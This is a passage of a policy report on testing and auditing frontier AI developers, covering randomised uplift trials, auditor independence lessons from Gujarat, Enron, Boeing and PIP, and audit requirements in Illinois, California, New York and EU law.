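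METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers 4% faster, though neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR (2026) thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the trial had lost the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI for $50 an hour, and the drop in pay from $150 in the first trial probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

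Hong and colleagues avoided most of this by blocking AI tools on the laboratory's devices and network. But an attacker in 2026 already has AI, so a comparison group restricted to search engines is increasingly unrealistic. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises many developers' risk thresholds for not specifying whether the comparison group has AI.

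A regulator that compared each new model only with the previous one could miss a gradual rise in novices' success rate. If five successive models each raised the rate by 20%, no single comparison would show a large increase, but the final rate would be about 2.5 times the starting rate.

### How many people does a trial need?

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task without a model, and a regulator wants to know whether the model doubles that to 10%. The regulator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. A standard formula gives the number of people in each group:

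n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two success rates are p₁ and p₂. This works out at 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. The trial would therefore need about 860 people, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% on false alarms for new claims, which raises the number to about 730 per group.

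Finding that many suitable people is difficult. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of a model before its release in which over 7,000 people were invited and 527 usable teams remained. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats separately, with three groups for each, so each group had about 44 teams on average.

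The numbers become absurd for rare events:

| Rate without the model | Rate with the model | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | About 23,500 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | About 23.5 million |

Even with unlimited volunteers, nobody could run a trial whose endpoint was a real catastrophe, so researchers have to measure a substitute, such as success at harmless laboratory tasks. Drug trials also use substitutes, called surrogate endpoints. For example, a trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. Researchers can check over the years whether people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes, but they can't check a laboratory task this way because there is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes to compare it with.

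Trials are therefore much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A group of 77 would be large enough to detect a jump in the success rate from 5% to 40%. But if a trial found little effect, the model might still greatly help a skilled and determined attacker, who is unlikely to volunteer for a study.

### Should AI need approval like a drug?

The licensing scheme in *Certified Safe* resembles drug approval, though governments would have to take several other steps first. The comparison is attractive because drug approval puts the burden of proof on the company. Some of the three common objections have better replies than others.

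One difficulty with trials is that an AI model isn't a fixed product. A pill has the same ingredients throughout a trial, but during Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, new models came out and the participants began using them. Researchers can keep the same version throughout a trial, and a regulator could demand a new trial after a major change, much as the FDA does. But a Phase 3 trial takes at least a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Faster trials would help, but they would miss slow effects.

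A general-purpose model also has no single use. A regulator could approve an AI system for specific uses, such as screening job applicants or reading X-rays, just as the FDA approves a drug for the uses on its label. The FDA had authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. Approving specific uses is a convincing answer for ordinary products. It doesn't work for misuse such as helping terrorists with weapons, because developers don't list misuses among a model's intended uses, and the regulator would have to guess which ones to test.

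The lack of an agreed endpoint is the hardest objection to answer. Doctors broadly agree that survival matters, but the two biology studies gave very different impressions of the same kind of risk. Agreement may come with practice, and until then a regulator could require several endpoints.

The comparison with drugs has another weakness. A drug company needs its trial to find an effect, so a small or careless trial will usually hurt its application. An AI developer would want the trial to find no dangerous effect, and a small or careless trial can easily miss one. The regulator would have to make the developer show that any uplift is below a fixed limit, which would give the developer a reason to pay for a larger trial. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, Hong and colleagues' trial would not have been enough for approval, because its margin of error extended to 2.6 times.

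### Which duties can a trial test?

Randomised trials are best suited to testing compliance with a ban on discrimination, provided that researchers can test the system as employers or lenders actually use it. They can also test compliance with duties not to mislead customers. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 students at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. The estimate across all courses was smaller and less certain. A company that advertised this tutor as a way to improve grades would have trouble defending the claim.

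A trial can test a promise not to release a model that gives novices "substantial" help with weapons only if the developer or the law also specifies the task, the comparison group and the largest acceptable increase in novices' success. Without those, a trial can estimate the model's effect but can't show whether the developer kept the promise. A broad duty to manage catastrophic risk adequately is even harder to test, because compliance also depends on security, on what attackers try and on how much risk society will accept.

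Many of the new duties on frontier developers concern the developers' own conduct, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. No trial can test compliance with these duties, so auditors still have to check it.

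## What have other industries learned about who chooses and pays the checker?

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and can replace them. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client, and a reputation for strictness may put off other clients. This can influence even honest auditors, because an audit involves dozens of small judgements, such as whether to ask for another log or accept a manager's explanation, and it is easy to settle each one in the client's favour.

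AI evaluators can face this problem even if they charge nothing. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator who wants to test the next model has to stay on good terms with the company that makes it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from factories in Gujarat, the Indian state where the same researchers also tested extra inspections. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards that looked strict: an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

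Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that many audits were worthless. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the regulator tested a different arrangement on 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for the new system, which ran for two years, and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system changed four things:

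- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Engineers from independent colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

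Towards the end, the engineers also back-checked plants in the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' pollution readings falsely showed compliance. The readings for airborne particles were especially suspicious. Auditors put 93% of plants within the legal limit, including 73% just below it, but the back-checks showed that 59% were over it.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported violations more often at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. Assigned auditors still reported far more particle readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

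Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For a common measure of organic pollution in water, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. But a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for much of the difference, which shrinks to 0.14 or 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have cut pollution most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

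The trial tested the four changes as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, give some hints. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors in the old system became more accurate after a back-check on one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. A pooled fee does little if the plant can still pick a lenient auditor, and so does random assignment if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

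Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking of auditors' work in January 2015, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study.

Parts of an AI audit would be harder to back-check than a pollution reading. A second engineer can sample the same outlet and expect a similar number, whereas two experts may disagree in good faith about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. But a second auditor could easily rerun a sample of tests or confirm the dates on a set of logs.

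### Enron and the inspectors of auditors

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using outside partnerships to hide losses and debts. A U.S. Senate investigation reported in July 2002 that Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, including $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had helped design several of the structures that its own auditors had to judge. In March 2001, it removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request.

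Enron's board reviewed Andersen's independence every year and saw no problem. At a hearing, a senator asked the former chairman of the board's audit committee whether he had ever known auditors to say they were too close to management. He said no, and added that auditors "would not last very long if they did that".

The partnerships were well within what Andersen had to examine, so a narrow audit was not to blame. Andersen's staff had raised concerns about them internally, and its dependence on the client is a much better explanation of why those concerns never reached the board. Langenbucher contrasts untested AI certifiers with auditors who have a reputation to lose, but that contrast is less reassuring given that Andersen had been building its reputation since 1913.

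Supervision was also weak. The accountants' trade association wrote the auditing standards, and the profession mostly disciplined itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, relied on auditors' work rather than repeating it. In fiscal year 2001 it properly reviewed the financial statements in only about 16% of companies' annual reports. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Financial Oversight of Enron* describes a "systemic and catastrophic failure" by the public and private watchdogs.

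Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the Congressional Research Service (2003) called perhaps the most far-reaching change to securities law since the 1930s. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private body under the SEC's supervision, to inspect audit firms. It also restricted the consulting that auditors can do for audit clients. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor.

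The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year by re-examining some of their audits. Its most serious kind of finding is that the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a finding:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
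| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most of these audits because they look risky and only some at random, so the figures don't show what share of all audits is deficient. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte.

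The combined rate for the Big Four fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. George Kramer, who spent twelve years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that better auditing explains all of this. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% or 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four reports for 2024 had the same date, but the dates of the 2025 reports were spread over nine weeks. He suspects that the board removed some of its inspectors' findings after the firms objected, but admits this is speculation because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections secret.

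EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and some of it is probably real, since all six firms had already been improving for a year. The PCAOB also still finds faults, including in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms that it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). But enforcement has dropped sharply. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed cases against auditors in 2025 before the PCAOB's chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. Inspection results abroad, meanwhile, have worsened. Regulators worldwide found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*.

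The published rate could fall because audits improved or because inspectors became more timid. Finding out which would require inspecting some of the same audits again, much as the engineers in Gujarat did. If an AI regulator published only the number of faults its auditors found, the public could not tell whether a drop meant fewer faults or more timid auditors.

Even Kramer credits pressure from the PCAOB's inspections with substantial improvements in auditing since 2002. The PCAOB can inspect audits at firms whose audit clients together make up about 80% of the American stock market by value, and it has to publish what it finds. Nobody inspects AI evaluators in this way. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw auditors' accreditation.

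### Boeing employees acting for the government

In aviation, the manufacturer employs some of the checkers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new American airliner, but it doesn't have enough engineers to examine everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues report that this delegation grew until Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

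In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. All three causes of failure seem to have contributed to the approval of MCAS.

The employees who acted for the FAA depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In an internal survey cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% of them perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

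The documents under review didn't reveal the fault either. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but an international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the company hadn't updated some of the certification documents to match. Reviewers could approve the documents in good faith without assessing the version of MCAS that ended up in the aircraft. An AI auditor who tests a model before its final round of training runs the same risk.

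A few dozen FAA staff supervised roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who held delegated powers. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Because the FAA is a government agency, putting a public official in charge would not have been enough unless that official had better access to the facts.

Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the manufacturer's employees who act on the agency's behalf, and it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of critical design features. The law also protects these employees from interference. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that a reorganisation had made such employees at Boeing more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoffs.

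In 2019 the FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each finished 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternate weeks.

The 737 MAX alone is a poor basis for judging delegation. American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, and many of their aircraft had gone through delegated approval. The 96% figure also includes parts, most of them probably routine. Company engineers know the design better than any outsider, and checking thousands of brackets would be a poor use of the FAA's time. The mistake was leaving Boeing with so much control over approving a new system that could overrule the pilots.

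### A valid certificate for fraudulent breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Throughout, PIP held a valid European certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body that it had chosen and paid. TÜV had examined PIP's quality system and design documents, both of which described the approved gel.

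An auditor could have caught the fraud by comparing PIP's purchases of medical gel with the number of implants it made, because the figures didn't match. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected the business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before TÜV's inspectors arrived. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines agency found the unapproved gel at the factory.

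There is little evidence that TÜV's fee caused the failure, though it did give TÜV a reason not to annoy its client, PIP. TÜV has always maintained that PIP deceived it too. The limited scope of the checks explains more of the failure, because the rules let a certifier approve an implant without opening one. The rules, and the authorities that were supposed to supervise certifiers, also let TÜV announce its visits in advance for a decade.

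Courts took years to decide whether TÜV owed the women anything. In *Schmitt*, a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice held in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the patient's claim, but in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients.

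A French commercial court held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest court annulled that reversal in 2018, and in May 2021, eleven years after inspectors discovered the fraud, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent.

The law on certification changed more decisively than the law on liability. Under the EU's medical device regulation of 2017, notified bodies must make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its products. A visit every five years isn't much, but manufacturers can no longer count on having time to hide evidence before an inspection.

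### When it works for the client to pay

People write reports about Enron and PIP because they failed, but nobody investigates the thousands of audits that lead a company to correct its accounts. Client-paid testing is also very common. Brundage and colleagues note that the safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. Most manufacturers of toasters and phone chargers seem to pay for their own tests without corrupting them.

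Several things probably make this easier for toasters than for AI. A testing laboratory has thousands of clients, so losing one hardly matters, whereas an AI evaluator with five equally large clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. The laboratory can measure whether a toaster overheats, and a rival laboratory can repeat the measurement. Retailers and insurers also want the test to be honest because a fire would cost them money. Frontier AI has few developers, many disputed criteria and hardly any insurers with experience of the worst risks. On all these points, an AI evaluator's position looks more like that of Andersen, which audited Enron, one of its largest clients.

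### What each remedy fixes

The histories suggest remedies for different faults, and it helps to keep them apart:

| Remedy | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | The client can't shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | The assigned auditor may lack the right skills |
| Pooled fees | The client can't use payment as a threat or reward | A fee set too low pays for a superficial audit |
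| Rotation | Auditor and client can't stay together for decades | The auditor still wants to please its next client |
| Bans on consulting | The auditor doesn't judge its own advice or risk losing a second income | The audit fee can be large enough to create dependence |
| Liability | A careless certificate can cost the certifier money | Compensation comes after the harm, often many years later |
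| Public inspectors | The inspector doesn't need the client's business | Small budgets and political pressure can weaken inspections |

Assigning auditors and pooling their fees have the strongest evidence, though it comes only from pollution audits in the state of Gujarat, where both were combined with back-checks. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Frontier AI has far fewer, and Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised safety evaluators employed only a few hundred people. If only two groups can test whether a model would help with biological weapons, a random draw between them adds little unpredictability, but it still takes the choice away from the developer, which is the main purpose of assigning auditors. A regulator could instead appoint the better-qualified group, as long as it gave its reasons.

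The audits should be affordable. An audit at assurance level AAL-2 costs roughly $1 million, so auditing ten developers once a year would cost about $10 million, or somewhat more if the companies are complicated. Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers, including insurers, large business customers, a pool run by a regulator and an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend any of them yet because there is little evidence on which works best. The regulator's pool is closest to what the Gujarat trial tested. Large customers are a weaker choice, since they care about their own losses and may not mind a risk that falls on everybody else.

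Rotating auditors looks weaker on its own. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reporting, and an auditor who expects to lose each client may value a reputation for leniency even more. After Enron, three former SEC chairmen argued for rotating audit firms, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. For AI, rotating firms would also lose the knowledge an auditor has built up of a developer's systems, though rotating individual staff would lose less of it.

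Banning auditors from consulting for the companies they audit costs little, and would have removed more than half of Andersen's income from Enron. But the remaining $25 million in audit fees was still a lot to lose. The line between consulting and auditing is also unclear for AI evaluators, because a group that helps a developer design its safeguards may later have to judge whether they work. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that people wait for a set period before moving between a developer and its auditor.

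Liability gives certifiers a reason to look beyond the documents if the law sets out what a careful certifier would do. Liability for carelessness is less harsh than the strict liability that Langenbucher opposes. The French courts asked whether TÜV had been careless, and PIP's purchase records made that question fairly concrete. The same question would be harder to answer for an AI auditor until the field agrees on what a competent audit includes. A small evaluation group also couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe.

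None of these changes would correct a badly chosen scope. An assigned, well-paid auditor who read only PIP's design documents could still have found nothing wrong. The terms of the audit must allow the auditor to test the actual product and see the records that would show a fraud. Somebody must also check some of the auditor's work.

### Should AI auditors be public or private?

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compare nine auditing systems, mostly American, to work out who should audit advanced AI. Their reasoning has three steps:

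1. Decide how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are poorly understood, the information is sensitive, or the company's claims are expensive to verify. Critical audits need auditors who are independent of the company.
2. Ask who can do the work efficiently. This depends on how many audits there will be, how rare the necessary skills are, and who already has the staff and the access or could get them quickly.
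3. Choose the type of auditor that fits those answers. It could be a public body, an outside expert appointed by the government, an auditor chosen by the company, or the company's own staff.

In the cases studied, public bodies do much of the checking of aircraft and of cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. Private auditors do most of the checking of company accounts and radio devices, where there are far more audits to do and mistakes usually cause less harm.

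Applied to AI, the steps would divide the work between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies would take part directly in the most sensitive tests, such as those that require access to a model's internal workings and could reveal how to misuse it. Private auditors under public oversight could check a developer's governance and security, and run tests that need only the model's ordinary inputs and outputs. For the hypothetical developer that promised to test each model before release, a private auditor could check the committee's minutes, while government scientists would test what the model can do with its safeguards off.

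Stein and colleagues think a public body could feasibly audit frontier developers because there are so few of them. They still estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. Private companies can usually pay engineers more, so the government could struggle to recruit them. A public body without its own experts would have to accept the developer's explanations, as the FAA sometimes did with Boeing's.

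The argument's main weakness is that it infers how AI should divide the work from how other industries divide it. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the nine systems work well. They assume that a system is likely to be effective if its auditors suit the risks, which is plausible but untested. Aviation is also an awkward example for them. It ranks among the systems with the most public involvement, yet Boeing's own employees approved most of the 737 MAX, which shows that a government can be formally responsible for an audit and still leave most of it to the company.

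Experts appointed by the government may be the most promising of the four types for AI. They can come from private groups that already have the skills, and the developer can't choose or dismiss them. This arrangement is also the closest to the one that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful.

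## Which laws now require outside checks of frontier AI developers?

Illinois was the first US state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. The duty doesn't begin until 2028, and developers will choose their own auditors.

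### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits only of "large frontier developers". A company is in this group if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Operations used for fine-tuning and other later changes count towards the 10²⁶.

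Both thresholds leave gaps. A start-up needs no audit until it earns $500 million, even if it has already raised and spent billions on training. The other threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A developer that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computation than the threshold would also need no audit.

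From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to check its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to:

- publish a safety framework covering ten topics, such as its risk thresholds and the security of its model weights, and follow it
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of its risk assessments
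- send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework

"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

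The statute limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, although the law firm Cooley describes it as covering the whole Act. The duties to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor therefore doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident to the state, but might still find an unreported one, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

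In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them real power. The auditor must also describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The hypothetical developer's safety committee reviewed three releases on time and the fourth a day late. An Illinois auditor could conclude that the developer had substantially complied and still list the late review as a material deviation. The auditor wouldn't have to decide whether the tests the committee reviewed were any good. A framework only has to describe how the developer approaches each of the ten topics, so a developer with very lenient thresholds could pass. A developer could also weaken its framework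 halfway through the year, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

This is mostly a compliance review, though the part on internal controls includes a little adequacy review. It would still be a considerable improvement, because outsiders now mostly have to guess from public documents whether a developer kept its promises.

### Access and independence

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are sensible for documents that could help somebody steal a model, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare months of logs.

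The Act also doesn't mention running tests. A developer could argue that "materials" means documents, and an auditor who wanted to rerun an evaluation on the model might have to negotiate for access. Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level, AAL-2, includes rerunning some tests, so whether the auditor gets access will affect how much confidence the audit deserves. The Act sets no assurance level, so readers will have to infer it from the description of methods, which they may be unable to do if the developer has redacted too much.

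The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the results. But the auditor can still lose the client the next year, and that risk was the main problem for Gujarat's pollution auditors before the experiment there. It is also unclear whether a separate consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

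Illinois does not require auditors to be approved. The Act calls for "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for financial audits. Guha and colleagues object that AI has no settled equivalent, so the first few auditors may end up setting the standard themselves.

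### What happens after a bad audit?

The developer must publish a short summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove only what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

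The state doesn't automatically see more than the public does, because the Act allows the same redactions when the agency or the attorney general requests the report. Another part of the Act exempts unredacted audit reports that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some of them, perhaps through an investigation.

The 30 days start only when the auditor delivers the report. The Illinois General Assembly set a date in January 2028 for hiring the auditor but no deadline for finishing the audit. The duty to have a framework under Illinois law starts on that same day. The public might not see a first report until late 2028 or 2029.

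A bad audit finding carries no penalty by itself. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, and can do so if a developer breaks its own framework, makes a misleading statement, or fails to publish a required document, report an incident or have an audit. An auditor's report that a developer broke its framework would be useful evidence in such a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

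These sums are small for companies with revenue above $500 million. Releasing a model early could easily be worth more than $3 million, and then the deterrence condition fails even if detection is certain. The maximum penalty for skipping a first audit is no more than the likely cost of an AAL-2 audit, so a developer that skipped it would risk paying about as much as it had saved. Most developers would probably still comply, since they would lose customers and staff by publicly defying a safety law. But a developer with something serious to hide might accept a $1 million penalty to avoid the audit.

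### California has a plan for auditors but no duty to hire them

California's SB 53 came first, and much of the Illinois law follows it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models, SB 1047, then convened a working group to draw up a policy framework. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, but it doesn't require an audit. Ziosi describes the law as partly a way to collect evidence for later policies, because acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

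CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed two laws about auditors on the same day in September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The agency doesn't have to designate any IVOs by that date.

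An IVO must be free of the client's control and have enough technical experts. It may charge the client a market rate, but its fee can't depend on the results. The agency must have a way to remove IVOs for conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. The Illinois Act doesn't give any authority the job of removing auditors, even for careless work.

But SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO, and it expressly lets developers build and release AI systems without any audit. Designated IVOs must report each year on their methods, funding and any changes to their governance, but they don't have to publish what they find when they audit a client. An IVO can also keep its designation without checking compliance with state law.

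The draft that went to a July hearing of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026) would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency. The Senate passed the bill 31–7 before that hearing and later approved the final amendments 37–0, perhaps partly because there was less left to oppose.

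AB 1405, the other law, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, describes a version that requires auditors to enrol from January 2027 before they carry out a "covered audit", meaning an independent third-party audit required by state law. SB 53 requires no such audit, so a registry on those terms would have little effect on frontier developers until California passed a law requiring one.

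California is preparing to decide who is fit to audit an AI developer, while Illinois requires audits but lets developers choose who is fit to do them. The two laws fit together better than either legislature seems to have planned, because an Illinois developer could hire a California IVO and cite its designation as evidence of competence, though Illinois law doesn't require this.

New York's RAISE Act is closer to SB 53. It requires frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports, and Cooley confirms that it doesn't require an audit either. Large developers must register with the state, name contacts for officials, and help pay to run the scheme. Illinois copied the funding requirement, and its agency will divide its costs among the developers it oversees. This steady income could one day pay for inspections, but at present the fees mostly pay for administration.

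All these laws require developers to disclose how much they use outside evaluators. In Illinois, for example, the report with each new model must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

### The EU can inspect models itself

The EU's AI Act covers more developers than the Illinois law. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. It has no revenue threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and limit the risks they find, but the Act itself doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

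The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. A developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one can also skip it, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

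The second exception is realistic, given how few specialised evaluators exist, but developers could come to use it routinely. A developer can easily avoid finding an evaluator by offering a low fee and a short deadline. Signing the Code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign when it came out, and a developer that hasn't signed can try to show compliance with the Act in another way.

Another difference is that an evaluator under the Code measures what the model can do or how well its safeguards work, while an Illinois auditor checks what the company did. The hypothetical developer with the late committee meeting might pass the evaluation but have a deviation recorded in the audit, so ideally a developer would undergo both.

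The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents it has requested aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. Afterwards it can require the provider to fix a problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 200 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

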